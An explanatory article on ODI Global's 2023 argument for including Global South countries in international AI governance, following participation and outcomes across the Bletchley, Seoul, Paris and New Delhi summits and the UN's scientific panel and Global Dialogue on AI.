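# ODI Global on including the Global South in international AI governance

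## ODI Global and its 2023 call for a global say in AI rules

ODI Global is a London think tank that works on international development, inequality and humanitarian crises. On 25 October 2023, a week before the British government hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, it published a short comment, *International AI governance must be truly global* (2023). International AI governance is the collection of declarations, treaties, standards and institutions through which states set shared rules for artificial intelligence. ODI Global complained that the United States, China and the European Union were shaping those rules, and that hardly anyone was discussing how other countries would get a say. The comment does not use the phrase "Global South", but most of the countries it concerns belong there. The Global South is a loose political name for the countries of Africa, Latin America,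 and much of Asia and the Pacific. It overlaps imperfectly with the low- and middle-income countries, which the World Bank defines by national income per person. Chile and Uruguay, for example, are in Latin America but are too rich to count as middle-income.

ODI Global was founded in 1960 as the Overseas Development Institute. It changed its name in 2024 because, according to its *ODI Global* profile on ReliefWeb, the words "overseas development" no longer described its work or values. The change came with a hard reorganisation. Its chief executive, Sara Pantuliano, described closing whole programmes, including those on agriculture, water and education, in a 2025 speech recounted in On Think Tanks' *Beyond budgets*. Work on "digital societies", meaning how technology changes politics, rights and public services, continued. Most of ODI Global's digital output has little to do with international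 rules. Of the 20 most prominent items in its *Digital* listing in spring 2024, 11 belonged to a series on digital public finance and one dealt with international AI governance. The Open Data Institute, which also uses the name "ODI" and works on technology policy, is a separate organisation.

### How states make rules for AI

No world body regulates AI, and few people expect one to. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American foreign-policy think tank, the search for a single institution had faded by early 2024 because the problems were too varied, the actors too different and the geopolitics too difficult. Instead, there is a patchwork of declarations, treaties, standards and expert reviews. Governments sign declarations, often at summits, that set out shared aims but have no legal force. They also negotiate treaties, which bind the states that ratify them. The Council of Europe,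 a human-rights organisation of 46 states, completed one on AI in 2024. Standards bodies write technical specifications, for instance on how a company should test or document an AI system. These are mostly voluntary, but exporters end up complying because regulators and large buyers often ask for them. Expert bodies make no rules, but their reviews of the evidence influence which risks governments take seriously.

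Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* lists several more AI governance efforts, including the work of the G7 group of rich democracies, a network of government safety institutes that grew out of the Bletchley summit, and the EU's own legislation. Many of these have restricted membership. Sumaya Nur Adan made this point shortly before the summit in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, a post for the research organisation GovAI that gives her own views. She named four Global South countries among the 38 members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies, and five among the 29 members of the Global Partnership on AI. Claire Melamed of the United Nations Foundation raised the same problem in Devex's *Mind the AI gap* in March 2026, saying that over 100 countries were outside forums such as the G7 and G20.

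A say in AI rules matters even to countries that build no frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. One reason is that AI products cross borders. If a developer releases a system that is good at producing misinformation, Adan notes, people can use it to spread misinformation anywhere, and the system's biases and effects on jobs can spread too. Many of these countries also supply the industry with labelled data, minerals or energy. The rules themselves would also affect importing countries, which may see an agreement to keep powerful models or chips out of the wrong hands as holding back their development.

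### What ODI Global argued in October 2023

Most discussion before Bletchley was about what the summit could achieve. Typically, Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023), published a day after the ODI Global comment, argued that the summit would not deliver a new regulatory framework but could be a useful first step. ODI Global was more interested in who was taking part. It said three powers were driving the frameworks for AI: the US (mainly through its technology giants), the Chinese government, and the EU (through its AI Act). India had used its G20 presidency to work on digital public infrastructure (shared systems such as digital identity and payments), but wider global discussion was missing. Governments were also considering an expert panel to inform policy, but ODI Global saw little talk of how a diverse set of countries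 could take part in it on more equal terms.

It then gave three reasons for a wider approach.

The first argument concerns inequality between countries. ODI Global cited the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson for the historical claim that policy decisions help determine who gains from a technology. The argument is that countries write norms to suit their own interests, so if only a few countries write them, already large gaps will probably widen. This is plausible, but Acemoglu and Johnson write mostly about elites and workers inside a country, and ODI Global applies the lesson to relations between countries without explaining how the mechanism works there. A country that lacks computing power and skilled engineers may also gain little from rules it helped to write. Okolo and Raji (2026), in a chapter on AI governance and what they call the Majority World, ask for redistribution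 of resources alongside meaningful participation, which seems closer to what the inequality argument requires.

ODI Global's next reason was buy-in. Without broad consensus, it argued, some countries may refuse the norms, which could lead to a race to the bottom or something like an arms race. It linked this risk to the term "AI nationalism". Excluded countries might also adopt the technology more slowly and miss its benefits. The point about a race is weaker than the one about adoption, because the states best able to run a race in 2023 were the US and China, which ODI Global had just named as the states in charge. Bringing in Ghana or Bolivia would not obviously have slowed either of them. The buy-in argument depends on how a country far from the frontier could undermine the rules, which ODI Global did not explain but Adan did, as the next part shows.

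Its last reason was more about the international system than about AI. War and great-power rivalry were destabilizing that system, and critics had long complained that its institutions were inefficient and badly designed. New institutions for AI would be a chance to strengthen multilateralism, or cooperation among many states under common rules. But the rivalry and mistrust that make this desirable also make it harder for a large group of states to agree on anything.

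ODI Global ranked responsible technological development alongside the climate crisis in urgency, but its comment contains no scheme for fairer representation. It called for the conscious design of global governance, with shared prosperity as the aim, and said that this could be done only "with and for all of us". It did not say which forum should lead, how to allocate seats or votes, who should pay for poorer countries to take part, or whether companies should have a role. The remark about the expert panel comes closest to a concrete request, but it did not propose a rule for choosing the members. These omissions are reasonable in a short opinion piece, though they mean the comment is better evidence of ODI Global's objections than of the system it wanted.

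### Fairness, knowledge and compliance

Arguments for including more countries often run together three claims that are worth keeping apart, because they lead to different remedies.

The fairness argument is that people affected by AI and by the rules on it should have a say in those rules, even if their participation makes the rules no better. The knowledge argument is that governments and researchers outside the rich countries know about uses and harms that others miss, so rules written with them will work better. The compliance argument is that states that had no part in making a rule will distrust it and be slower to enforce it.

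If the goal is fairness, governments need real decision-making power. If the goal is knowledge, a committee could recruit good experts from Kenya or Bangladesh without giving their governments any power. If the goal is only compliance, negotiators would invite the countries whose refusal could do damage and might leave out the rest, probably including many of the poorest.

ODI Global relied mainly on arguments about fairness and compliance. Its fairness argument was about results, that exclusion will leave poor countries poorer relative to others. It did not spell out a right to be heard, whereas Adan wrote that because the leading countries' rules will affect the Global South, giving Global South countries a say is ethically important in itself. ODI Global mentioned knowledge in only part of a sentence, on the chance for countries to shape technology with "the insight of their societal norms",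 and its concern there was slower adoption rather than worse rules.

Others have put more emphasis on the Global South's knowledge. Adan pointed to its policy and technical expertise, to the experience of countries that gather and label data for AI companies, and to problems with AI that rich countries meet less often. Anthony, Sharma and Noor (2024), in *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, argued that supposedly universal principles such as "trustworthy" or "human-centered" AI reflect assumptions from well-resourced countries, and that these assumptions affect how developers train models and whom the models serve. Their Carnegie Endowment paper also cites a 2021 poll by the Lloyd's Register Foundation in which distrust of AI was highest among people in lower-income countries. The poll is suggestive, but it measured people's views of the technology and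 does not show that their governments distrust international AI rules, still less that they would break them.

Adan's case for compliance is the fullest of these and includes the step that ODI Global left out. AI capabilities spread as development gets cheaper and know-how travels, so those that a few countries have today will eventually reach many more. For some dangers, one lax country is enough to expose everyone. Her example is a state that fails to stop the publication of dangerous software for designing biological agents, which needs relatively little computing power. Rich countries will therefore need these governments to comply later, and Adan expects governments to stay more committed to a process they joined at the start. Early agreements can also lock in a framing that latecomers will not accept. Exclusion also leaves room for rivals such as China, which had been building ties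 through its Belt and Road investments and had announced an AI study group within the BRICS group of emerging economies.

Her historical evidence is weaker. She cited the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, both of which rich countries negotiated largely among themselves, and wrote that they "seemingly faltered" because exclusion created mistrust. But France pulled out of the investment talks in 1998 and the European Parliament voted down the counterfeiting agreement in 2012, so opposition within rich countries was a large part of why both failed.

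Adan also set out the case for small groups, which ODI Global did not discuss. A small group can reach agreement faster. At least for now, most of the risk comes from the few countries that host the leading companies, so an agreement among them might remove most of it. Rules that start in a small group can also spread. The EU's data protection law influenced legislation far beyond Europe, and a minimum tax on companies that began in the OECD and G20 grew to cover more than 130 countries.

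Much of this disagreement depends on the kind of rule. Where a rule applies to a few large developers, such as a duty to test a model before release, the governments that host them can enforce it, and leaving other governments out reduces compliance little. Adan's argument is strong for rules that every government has to enforce on its own territory. The fairness claim is separate from enforcement, because a small group of governments could write effective testing rules for models used worldwide without giving most of the world a say in them.

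### ODI Global's later record

ODI Global has returned to AI many times since 2023, but seldom to the question of who writes international rules. Its next comment, *Has AI ushered in an existential crisis of trust in democracy?*, appeared on 18 January 2024 and is about disinformation. It describes the EU's AI Act, a US executive order and the G7's code of conduct as attempts to control AI-generated content that do not address the deeper causes of public mistrust. It briefly covers unequal power over AI, noting that investment and innovation are concentrated in a few countries and that technology companies pay less attention to the languages and circumstances of the Global South. It does not discuss who should take part in making the rules.

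A week later, on 25 January, an episode of ODI Global's podcast *Think Change* discussed how AI could become a force for social good. Pantuliano hosted and senior research fellow Stephanie Diepeveen spoke, both from ODI Global. The guests were Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, and Gabriela Ramos, then an assistant director-general of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. The advertised subjects were ethics, inequality and that year's elections. International rule-making was at most a minor topic, although ODI Global listed the October comment as further reading.

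Its research the following year was more practical. In *Getting to grips with AI*, Long, Botton and Nandakumar (2025) looked at how finance ministries use AI to detect tax fraud or forecast cash flow, and warned that many ministries lack the digital systems these tools need. ODI Global gave the international summits little attention, though it published a piece on the 2025 Paris summit, with a title about geopolitical rivalry derailing AI governance, and later commissioned an outside essay on the G20 from Anita Gurumurthy and Nandini Chami of IT for Change.

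The most specific idea from ODI Global's work came from a roundtable on AI and "just transitions" that it held in November 2025. Participants said that a few powerful firms and governments set the agenda for AI governance, and that small island states risk losing control of their own development if they are excluded from it. One unnamed participant suggested an arrangement like the Nagoya Protocol, under which users of genetic resources share the benefits with the countries that provide them. Communities that supply minerals, energy, labour or data for AI would similarly get a share of the benefits. This addresses the inequality argument more directly than a seat at a summit would. ODI Global states that its summary of the roundtable does not represent a consensus.

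The podcast *Think Change* gave AI rule-making little attention for some time. Its episode of 18 December 2025, on trends for the coming year, discussed AI alongside aid cuts, conflict and economic nationalism, and described regulation as having fallen behind the technology. Urvashi Aneja, founder of the research group Digital Futures Lab, was a guest. An episode of 25 June 2026 returned to AI and disinformation.

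*AI in a burning world*, the 2026 episode on AI's impact on the climate, was recorded during London Climate Action Week and comes closest to the 2023 comment. Its advertised questions about the energy and water that data centres consume include who sets the rules for AI and whose interests come first. Divij Joshi, a research fellow at ODI Global, spoke alongside the guests Joaquim Levy, a former finance minister of Brazil, and Fiona Macklin of Apolitical.

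In its strategy for 2026–2031, ODI Global keeps this general conviction and promises platforms for voices that are absent from global policy discussions. It also blames poorly regulated AI systems, among other things, for the erosion of rights. The strategy treats technological change as a theme across its four priorities, none of which is AI governance. In 2023 ODI Global saw new AI institutions as a chance to strengthen multilateralism, which it now describes as "imperilled" in a world where states increasingly use multilateral institutions to further their own power.

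## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Since ODI Global published its comment, Britain has hosted an AI summit at Bletchley Park, South Korea in Seoul, France in Paris and India in New Delhi. The series has no charter or fixed membership. The host decides what to discuss and whom to invite, and no rule stopped any of the four from inviting more countries. A government that dislikes the declaration can decline to sign it.

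| Summit | Who signed | Low- and middle-income signatories | What they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Ten: Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Türkiye, Ukraine | To study the risks of frontier AI together and develop national policies on them |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers of 27 countries and the EU; leaders of ten countries and the EU | Nine among the ministers (Mexico was new; Brazil and China were missing), none among the leaders | Ministers: to identify when a model's risks become severe. Leaders: to link their safety institutes |
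| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries on the day, the EU and the African Union Commission, but not the US or UK | Brazil, China, India, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, among others | To make AI open, inclusive and sustainable |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two organisations at first, more later | About 40 | To "take note" of voluntary schemes for sharing AI resources |

### Who went to Bletchley Park, and why

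The British government planned for about 100 participants from "a small number of countries", companies, universities and civil society groups that had already done some thinking on the subject, according to its introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). Matt Clifford, one of the organisers, attributed the limit to the size of the venue and the wish for a tightly focused discussion, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). About 150 people attended.

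Officials limited the agenda of the Bletchley Park summit to two kinds of risk from frontier AI: misuse, such as help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of human control over advanced systems. They accepted that misinformation, bias and mass automation also mattered, but thought existing international processes should deal with them, naming those of the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7. This left problems that many low- and middle-income countries already had to forums that mostly exclude those countries. The summit included some of them, but it was about models that only China among them was building.

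Sebastián Lehuedé, then a researcher at the University of Cambridge, made a similar complaint in the week of the summit. He cited a planned Google data centre in a drought-hit part of Santiago, which residents opposed because it would have used 169 litres of water a second, and Kenyan workers who labelled disturbing material for less than $2 an hour. He belonged to a Chilean research group on the future of AI in which almost half the members studied environmental questions and nobody studied rogue machines. A different guest list would probably have produced a different agenda, but his prediction that the summit would address only misuse and loss of control was too strong. According to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), participants also discussed elections, discrimination and countries that lack the means to build AI but will be affected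 by it, though equity came last in the summary's list of eight policy ideas for future sessions.

Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African countries at Bletchley Park. ESG Investor's *Inclusivity Key to Minimising AI's Social Harms* notes that Brazil and Chile attended from South America and no country attended from Central America. India was the only South Asian country, and Rwanda was the only one of the 28 countries that the World Bank then classed as low-income. The imbalance was worse outside government. Of the 46 academic and civil society bodies on the attendee list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), only two, excluding those from China, were from low- or middle-income countries: the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights and the National University of Córdoba in Argentina.

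Hall and Ray (2023), in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, attribute some of this to logistics. Organisers confirmed places for non-government participants a month or less before the summit, when a British visa took three weeks on average and travel funding was hard to find. A host can remove these obstacles much more easily than it can change where AI companies are based.

### What Bletchley Park produced

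In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments recognised that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, to develop their own policies in response, and to meet again. In one passage, they welcomed approaches that help developing countries build AI capacity.

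On the second day, a smaller group of governments reached a more concrete agreement. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), leaders of ten countries and the EU, together with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, backed testing new models before and after release. The ten countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US, all of them high-income. Hall and Ray write that a Chinese vice-minister attended closed meetings that day, but China is not on the list. The governments planned to share test results with other countries where companies would deploy the models, if they could do so safely, and to help developing countries build their own testing capacity "as appropriate". A country like Kenya might therefore receive results and training, but it would have no part in deciding what the tests should look for.

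ODI Global had warned a week earlier that a few powers were setting the terms and that wider discussion was missing. This was too pessimistic about attendance. Ten low- and middle-income governments signed the declaration, and British ministers claimed in UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that the signatories represented most of the world's population and economy. That is true, although China and India account for about a third of the world's people. But 144 of the UN's 193 member states neither attended nor were represented by the EU, which is closer to what ODI Global feared.

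Results were mixed on the expert panel, where ODI Global had seen little talk of involving diverse countries. Governments at the summit backed a report on the science of AI safety, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with an advisory panel of representatives from participating countries. This gave Nigeria and the Philippines a route onto the panel, but not Ghana and Bangladesh, which Britain had not invited to the two-day summit. ODI Global's warning holds up best on safety testing, where those who agreed to act were almost exactly the group it had said was already in charge, except that China was absent.

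Britain and its partners also announced £80 million for AI development work in Africa. The money may well have helped people there more than a paragraph in a declaration would, but it is aid, and the donors decide how to spend it.

### The case for a small meeting

Only a few governments host frontier developers, so Rwanda's agreement to a testing plan adds little. A narrow agenda also makes agreement easier. Hall and Ray disliked the emphasis on catastrophic risk, but they suspected that 27 countries could agree more easily on vague long-term dangers than on disinformation or other threats to democracy. Getting the United States and China to sign anything on AI was an achievement, given how bad their relations were.

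Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, defended the Bletchley summit in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He argued mainly that without Bletchley there would have been no summit, since nobody else was offering to hold a better one. He said the pioneers of the internet never had this kind of conversation about misuse, and that people now suffer cyber attacks as a result. He thought inviting China was the big decision, because principles China had not signed would not be global. He also valued the promise of further meetings, because they give officials and companies deadlines.

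This is a good argument for holding the summit but a weaker one for limiting the guest list, since a few more ministers from Africa or Central America would hardly have stopped China and the US from signing. Both countries later signed in New Delhi alongside 85 others. A small meeting helps more when countries are trying to agree on something specific. Jessica Galissaire, of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, told Euronews (2025) after the Paris summit that when this many countries draft a text, the search for a common denominator often yields platitudes. The testing plan is better evidence for small meetings than the Bletchley Declaration.

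The usual reply is that absent states have little reason to follow rules they did not shape. Adan made this argument before the summit, but allowed that Bletchley might partly break the pattern of closed forums. Martin accepts much of it. He doubts that the governments of most of the world's people will go along with what could look like an Anglo-American discussion, and he expects Nigeria and Brazil to demand more say. Developing countries also have alternatives, since China, as Lehuedé noted, openly courted them with a Global AI Governance Initiative launched two weeks before Bletchley.

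The reply is not a very strong criticism of Bletchley itself, because the declaration made no demands on the countries that were absent. It becomes stronger once tests designed by ten governments become the standard everywhere. A regulator in Accra who has to rely on foreign test results would want to know whether anyone had tested the model in Twi, but has no obvious way to make sure someone does.

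### Seoul and Paris

The Seoul summit kept roughly the same countries and added "innovation" and "inclusivity" to the agenda. The texts in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) show that there was still an inner and an outer group. On 21 May 2024, the leaders of the same ten rich countries and the EU signed the main declaration, promising to include a wide range of international stakeholders in conversations about AI governance. They also agreed to develop a network for the science of AI safety. Kenya joined when the network of safety institutes launched that November, so the inner group was not completely closed.

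Ministers from the larger group met the next day and issued a statement that is more precise about danger than the Bletchley text. They agreed to help identify thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe, for instance if it could meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon, and hoped to have proposals ready for Paris. They also wanted testing methods to account for cultural and linguistic diversity, the one point on which the safety work and the concerns of poorer countries clearly overlap.

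Many of those countries' concerns are more ordinary. Chatham House's *The Seoul AI summit should put local capacity at the heart* (2024) gives the example of Rwanda, which in 2020 announced a ten-year partnership with the British company Babylon to deliver many of its primary health services. Babylon ran into financial trouble in 2023 and some basic services suffered. Rwanda attended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, but a threshold for catastrophic risk does not address this kind of dependence. Chatham House wanted donors to go beyond consulting local organisations and give people more control over how technology is developed and used.

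France opened the Paris summit to many more countries and made India co-chair. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that 58 countries, not including the US or Britain, signed a statement that called for wider access to AI and warned against market concentration. The French presidency had said that more countries might still sign, and later counts are slightly higher. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill, reporting for Reuters, quoted a British spokesperson who said Britain would sign only what was in its national interest. The US gave no immediate reason for not signing.

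The first declaration with broad support from the Global South therefore lacked the signature of the United States, where most frontier developers are based. The Trump administration, which had taken office three weeks earlier, opposed AI regulation for reasons unrelated to the longer guest list. The agenda had also moved away from safety under a European host, a change that RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* criticised as a turn to boosterism.

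### New Delhi: hosting, signing and influence

India hosted the series' first summit in the Global South from 16 to 20 February 2026. More than half a million people attended, and over 100 countries and international organisations sent delegations. India's IT minister said 86 countries and two organisations had signed the declaration, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026), though some reports counted all 88 as countries. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), and the total reached 92 by March. The list in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) includes twelve African states, up from three at Bletchley, but not Nigeria or South Africa.

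The signatories promised very little. They "take note" of three voluntary initiatives: a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of successful uses for other countries to copy, and a shared library of safety tools and benchmarks. In diplomatic language, taking note of something stops short of endorsing it. The declaration does not mention frontier AI or loss of control, which helps to explain how the US, China, Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine could all sign.

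Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) credits the summit with a more representative group of signatories and with treating AI as a route to development as well as a source of risk. But the South African think tank calls the commitments minimal and "operationally thin". The declaration offers no solution to the shortages of infrastructure, computing power and capital that keep AI out of reach, and the $250 billion in investment overshadowed anything governments agreed. The think tank also regrets that middle powers formed no new coalition, whereas the Paris summit produced one on sustainable AI and the earlier summits led to safety institutes.

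The South Centre, a policy organisation that developing countries set up and run, takes a more positive view. In its brief, Aishwarya Narayanan and Danish argue that India showed how to make developing countries' priorities central to the global agenda, and that the declaration sets out those priorities in a form others can refine. They concede that its language is aspirational. They also say that a fragmented system of overlapping forums has sometimes pushed those priorities aside.

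Both assessments are compatible with India having gained real influence over the agenda. It chose the themes, and safety had to compete for attention with access, skills and energy use. There is less evidence that India influenced what powerful actors do. The best candidates are two voluntary commitments by AI companies, to study how people use their systems and to improve testing across languages and cultures. These fit India's priorities and could be useful well beyond India. But companies are to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima framework of the G7, which India does not belong to. India also has a huge market and a large technology industry to bargain with, so its success is little evidence of whether the Gambia or Bhutan, which also signed, changed anything.

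Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026), published during the New Delhi summit, argued that the event was too crowded to produce meaningful rules and that smaller expert or regional meetings should develop solutions for larger gatherings to adopt. This differs from the British approach in 2023. Chatham House wanted the small meetings to draw on people from around the world and countries such as Brazil, Singapore and Switzerland to build consensus. It also warned against reproducing existing inequalities of power. A meeting of 15 governments could, for example, include five from Africa. The South Centre would instead take the New Delhi priorities to the United Nations, where every member state has a seat.

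## The UN advisory body, the Global Digital Compact and what followed

Every UN member state has a seat in the General Assembly, but until 2026 the UN had no regular meeting on AI rules. The process that created one began in October 2023, the month of ODI Global's comment, when Secretary-General António Guterres formed a High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. Its 39 members came from 33 countries and served in a personal capacity. Carme Artigas, a Spanish official, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, co-chaired it. In December 2023 the body published an interim report that set out principles, starting with inclusive governance for the benefit of all.

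*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, contains seven recommendations. Its case for wider participation rests largely on fairness and compliance, as ODI Global's did.

| Recommendation | What it would do | What states would get |
|---|---|---|
| International scientific panel | Review the evidence on AI every year, with shorter digests and urgent reports in between | Shared information, and a voice only through the experts |
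| Policy dialogue | Bring governments, companies and civil society together twice a year | A voice |
| AI standards exchange | Keep a register of technical standards and look for gaps | An indirect voice, through national standards bodies |
| Capacity development network | Link training centres and share expertise, data and computing power | Resources |
| Global fund for AI | Pay for basic skills, data and computing power where countries lack them | Resources |
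| Global AI data framework | Set common principles for training data and model terms for sharing it | Possibly resources, if countries get better terms for their data |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | Coordinate the other six | Nothing directly |

None of the advisory body's seven recommendations would give states a vote on rules for AI. The body discussed an international AI agency, which might have given them one, but left the idea for later.

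### Seven countries in everything, 118 in nothing

The advisory body's best-known finding is a count of who takes part in AI governance outside the UN. It sampled seven initiatives:

- the OECD's AI principles (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
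- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the ministers' statement from Seoul (2024)

Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US took part in all of them, and 118 countries took part in none. Of the UN's 193 member states, the other 68 took part in some, and 44 of those joined only one or two.

The figure of seven is less striking than it looks, because only G7 members could join the G7 statement and so no more than seven countries could have joined everything. Without that statement in the sample, nine countries would have joined every initiative, since the two that joined six can only have missed the G7 one. The number that joined none would still be 118, because every G7 member also joined the other six.

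The figure of 118 is therefore more informative. It includes 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group, 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group and 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. One country is from the other two groups, which cover Europe and its Western partners and have 52 members in total.

Still, the count measures only signatures, so Rwanda gets the same score for Bletchley as Britain, which decided whom to invite. It excludes regional agreements and UN agreements such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. Some absent countries could also have joined an agreement. Egypt, for example, has adopted the OECD's AI principles without being an OECD member.

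The figure of 118 could also fall without much changing. Only six African countries had joined anything in the sample, and two of them, Nigeria and South Africa, are not listed as New Delhi signatories, so at least eight of the twelve African states that signed there must be among the 118. Adding the New Delhi declaration to the sample would count them as included, although it committed them to almost nothing.

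### What governments kept and what they dropped

Governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation, on 22 September 2024 at the UN's Summit of the Future in New York. The advisory body had published its final report only three days earlier, so that report is unlikely to have had much influence on the text, but negotiators had been able to read the interim report since December 2023.

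In the Compact, governments agreed to create the scientific panel and start the dialogue. They asked the Secretary-General to report on voluntary ways to pay for capacity-building, but did not agree to create a fund. Capacity-building means help with the skills, data, computing power and institutions a country needs to use and regulate AI. Governments also encouraged standards bodies to cooperate and sent data governance to a separate working group. The UN later turned its technology envoy's office into an Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which covers more than AI.

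Settling the details took almost another year. On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325. The dialogue it set up meets once a year for up to two days, half as often as the advisory body wanted. The panel must produce one summary report a year, and thematic briefs if it sees a need. The advisory body had also wanted governments to use the dialogue to share information about serious AI incidents, but the resolution's list of topics does not include this.

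Neither body may deal with military AI. In *Deficits, Gaps, and Compromises in the UN's “Governing AI for Humanity”*, Scott Timcke (2024) of Research ICT Africa had already criticised the advisory body for setting weapons aside, calling this a significant error given recent changes on the battlefield. Consensus would have been much harder to reach with weapons included, but the exclusion keeps some of the gravest uses of AI out of the only regular forum that every country can attend.

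The resolution also provided no new money, so the UN has to support both bodies from existing resources. Help with travel for people from developing countries depends on voluntary donations, and a ministry that cannot pay for flights to Geneva may be unable to attend even if it has a seat. The Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN reaches AI consensus* treats predictable funding as a precondition for trust in the two bodies.

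### Choosing the scientific panel

The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General runs an open call, considers nominations from governments and recommends a list of people for the General Assembly to appoint. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, UN staff cannot serve, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. The list must also balance regions and genders and take account of candidates from countries at different levels of technological development. There were more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

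One co-chair must come from a developed country and one from a developing country. Members chose Yoshua Bengio, who also led the scientific report that governments backed at Bletchley, and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

Appointing the panel is the only step in the process on which states have held a recorded vote. The United States requested the vote, and its representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to two. Only Paraguay joined the US in voting against it, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. Ukraine objected only to a Russian nominee whom its representative linked to a state-owned bank, but the vote covered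 the whole list. Small states therefore outvoted the most powerful country in AI, but they could only accept or reject the 40 names the Secretary-General had picked.

The panel's powers are narrow. It synthesises existing research, and its reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing any. The resolution gives it no right to inspect a company's models or demand data. In *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South*, a paper that gives the author's own views, Danish (2026) wanted the panel to estimate how much value AI companies extract from developing countries' data, map which forums neglect those countries' priorities, and advocate for resources so that those countries can take part. The mapping fits the mandate well. Valuing exported data would probably need new research, and advocacy is hard to reconcile with a duty not to prescribe policy.

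The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July. According to the United Nations (2026), the preliminary report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to human rights and child safety, and the first comprehensive report is due in 2027. Bengio warned at the release that scientists cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Ressa said that the forces driving AI forward are not the ones that will deliver its benefits.

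The panel's brief on capacity-building, published on 20 November 2026, is a better test of whether a more diverse group asks different questions. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises its findings. Countries can benefit from AI without building frontier models, and task-specific tools in health and agriculture already have documented benefits. Models perform much worse in many underrepresented languages, and in some of them users can get around safety protections more easily. Test sets written with native speakers would let a country check this for itself. Researchers had already found these language gaps, so the panel discovered little. But it chose capacity-building as a subject, as China's representative had urged in February, and it presented weak language coverage as a safety problem as well as a matter of fairness.

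### The first dialogue in Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries attended the first UN dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports over 3,000 participants, including more than 60 ministers. If the delegations had shared two eight-hour days equally, each would have had less than six minutes to speak. Only 75 countries had joined any of the advisory body's sampled initiatives, so more than 80 of the delegations must have come from countries that had joined none.

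The dialogue cannot adopt rules or give out money. Its formal product is a summary by the two co-chairs, who in 2026 were the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. They saw four areas of emerging convergence, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces. The first is that AI has great promise if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access. The second is that divides in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills determine who benefits. The third is that human rights, and children in particular, need protection. The fourth is that no government or company can govern AI alone. Few governments would publicly object to any of these points, which limits how much the agreement means.

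The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) called for something firmer, "measurable, financed, and auditable outcomes", and made seven demands. The UN could meet some of them, such as closer partnerships between developing countries and support for open-source AI. Others would need powers that the dialogue lacks, such as mandatory technology transfer and control by developing countries over how others mine their national data. The co-chairs' summary comes close to the South Centre's view that access to AI without the capability to use it is not inclusion, but nothing close to mandatory transfer appears among the four areas of convergence.

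*Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), which Chatham House published a month after the meeting, has lower expectations and accepts that the UN cannot bind the US or China. Chatham House sees more promise in a proposal from Geneva for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing initiatives and let smaller coalitions go ahead on particular problems. Costa Rica suggested a minimum level of compatibility between national rules by 2027. Chatham House says this would mean common terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and tests in several languages. A developer in a poorer country could then show once that a product was safe, without paying to certify it again for every market.

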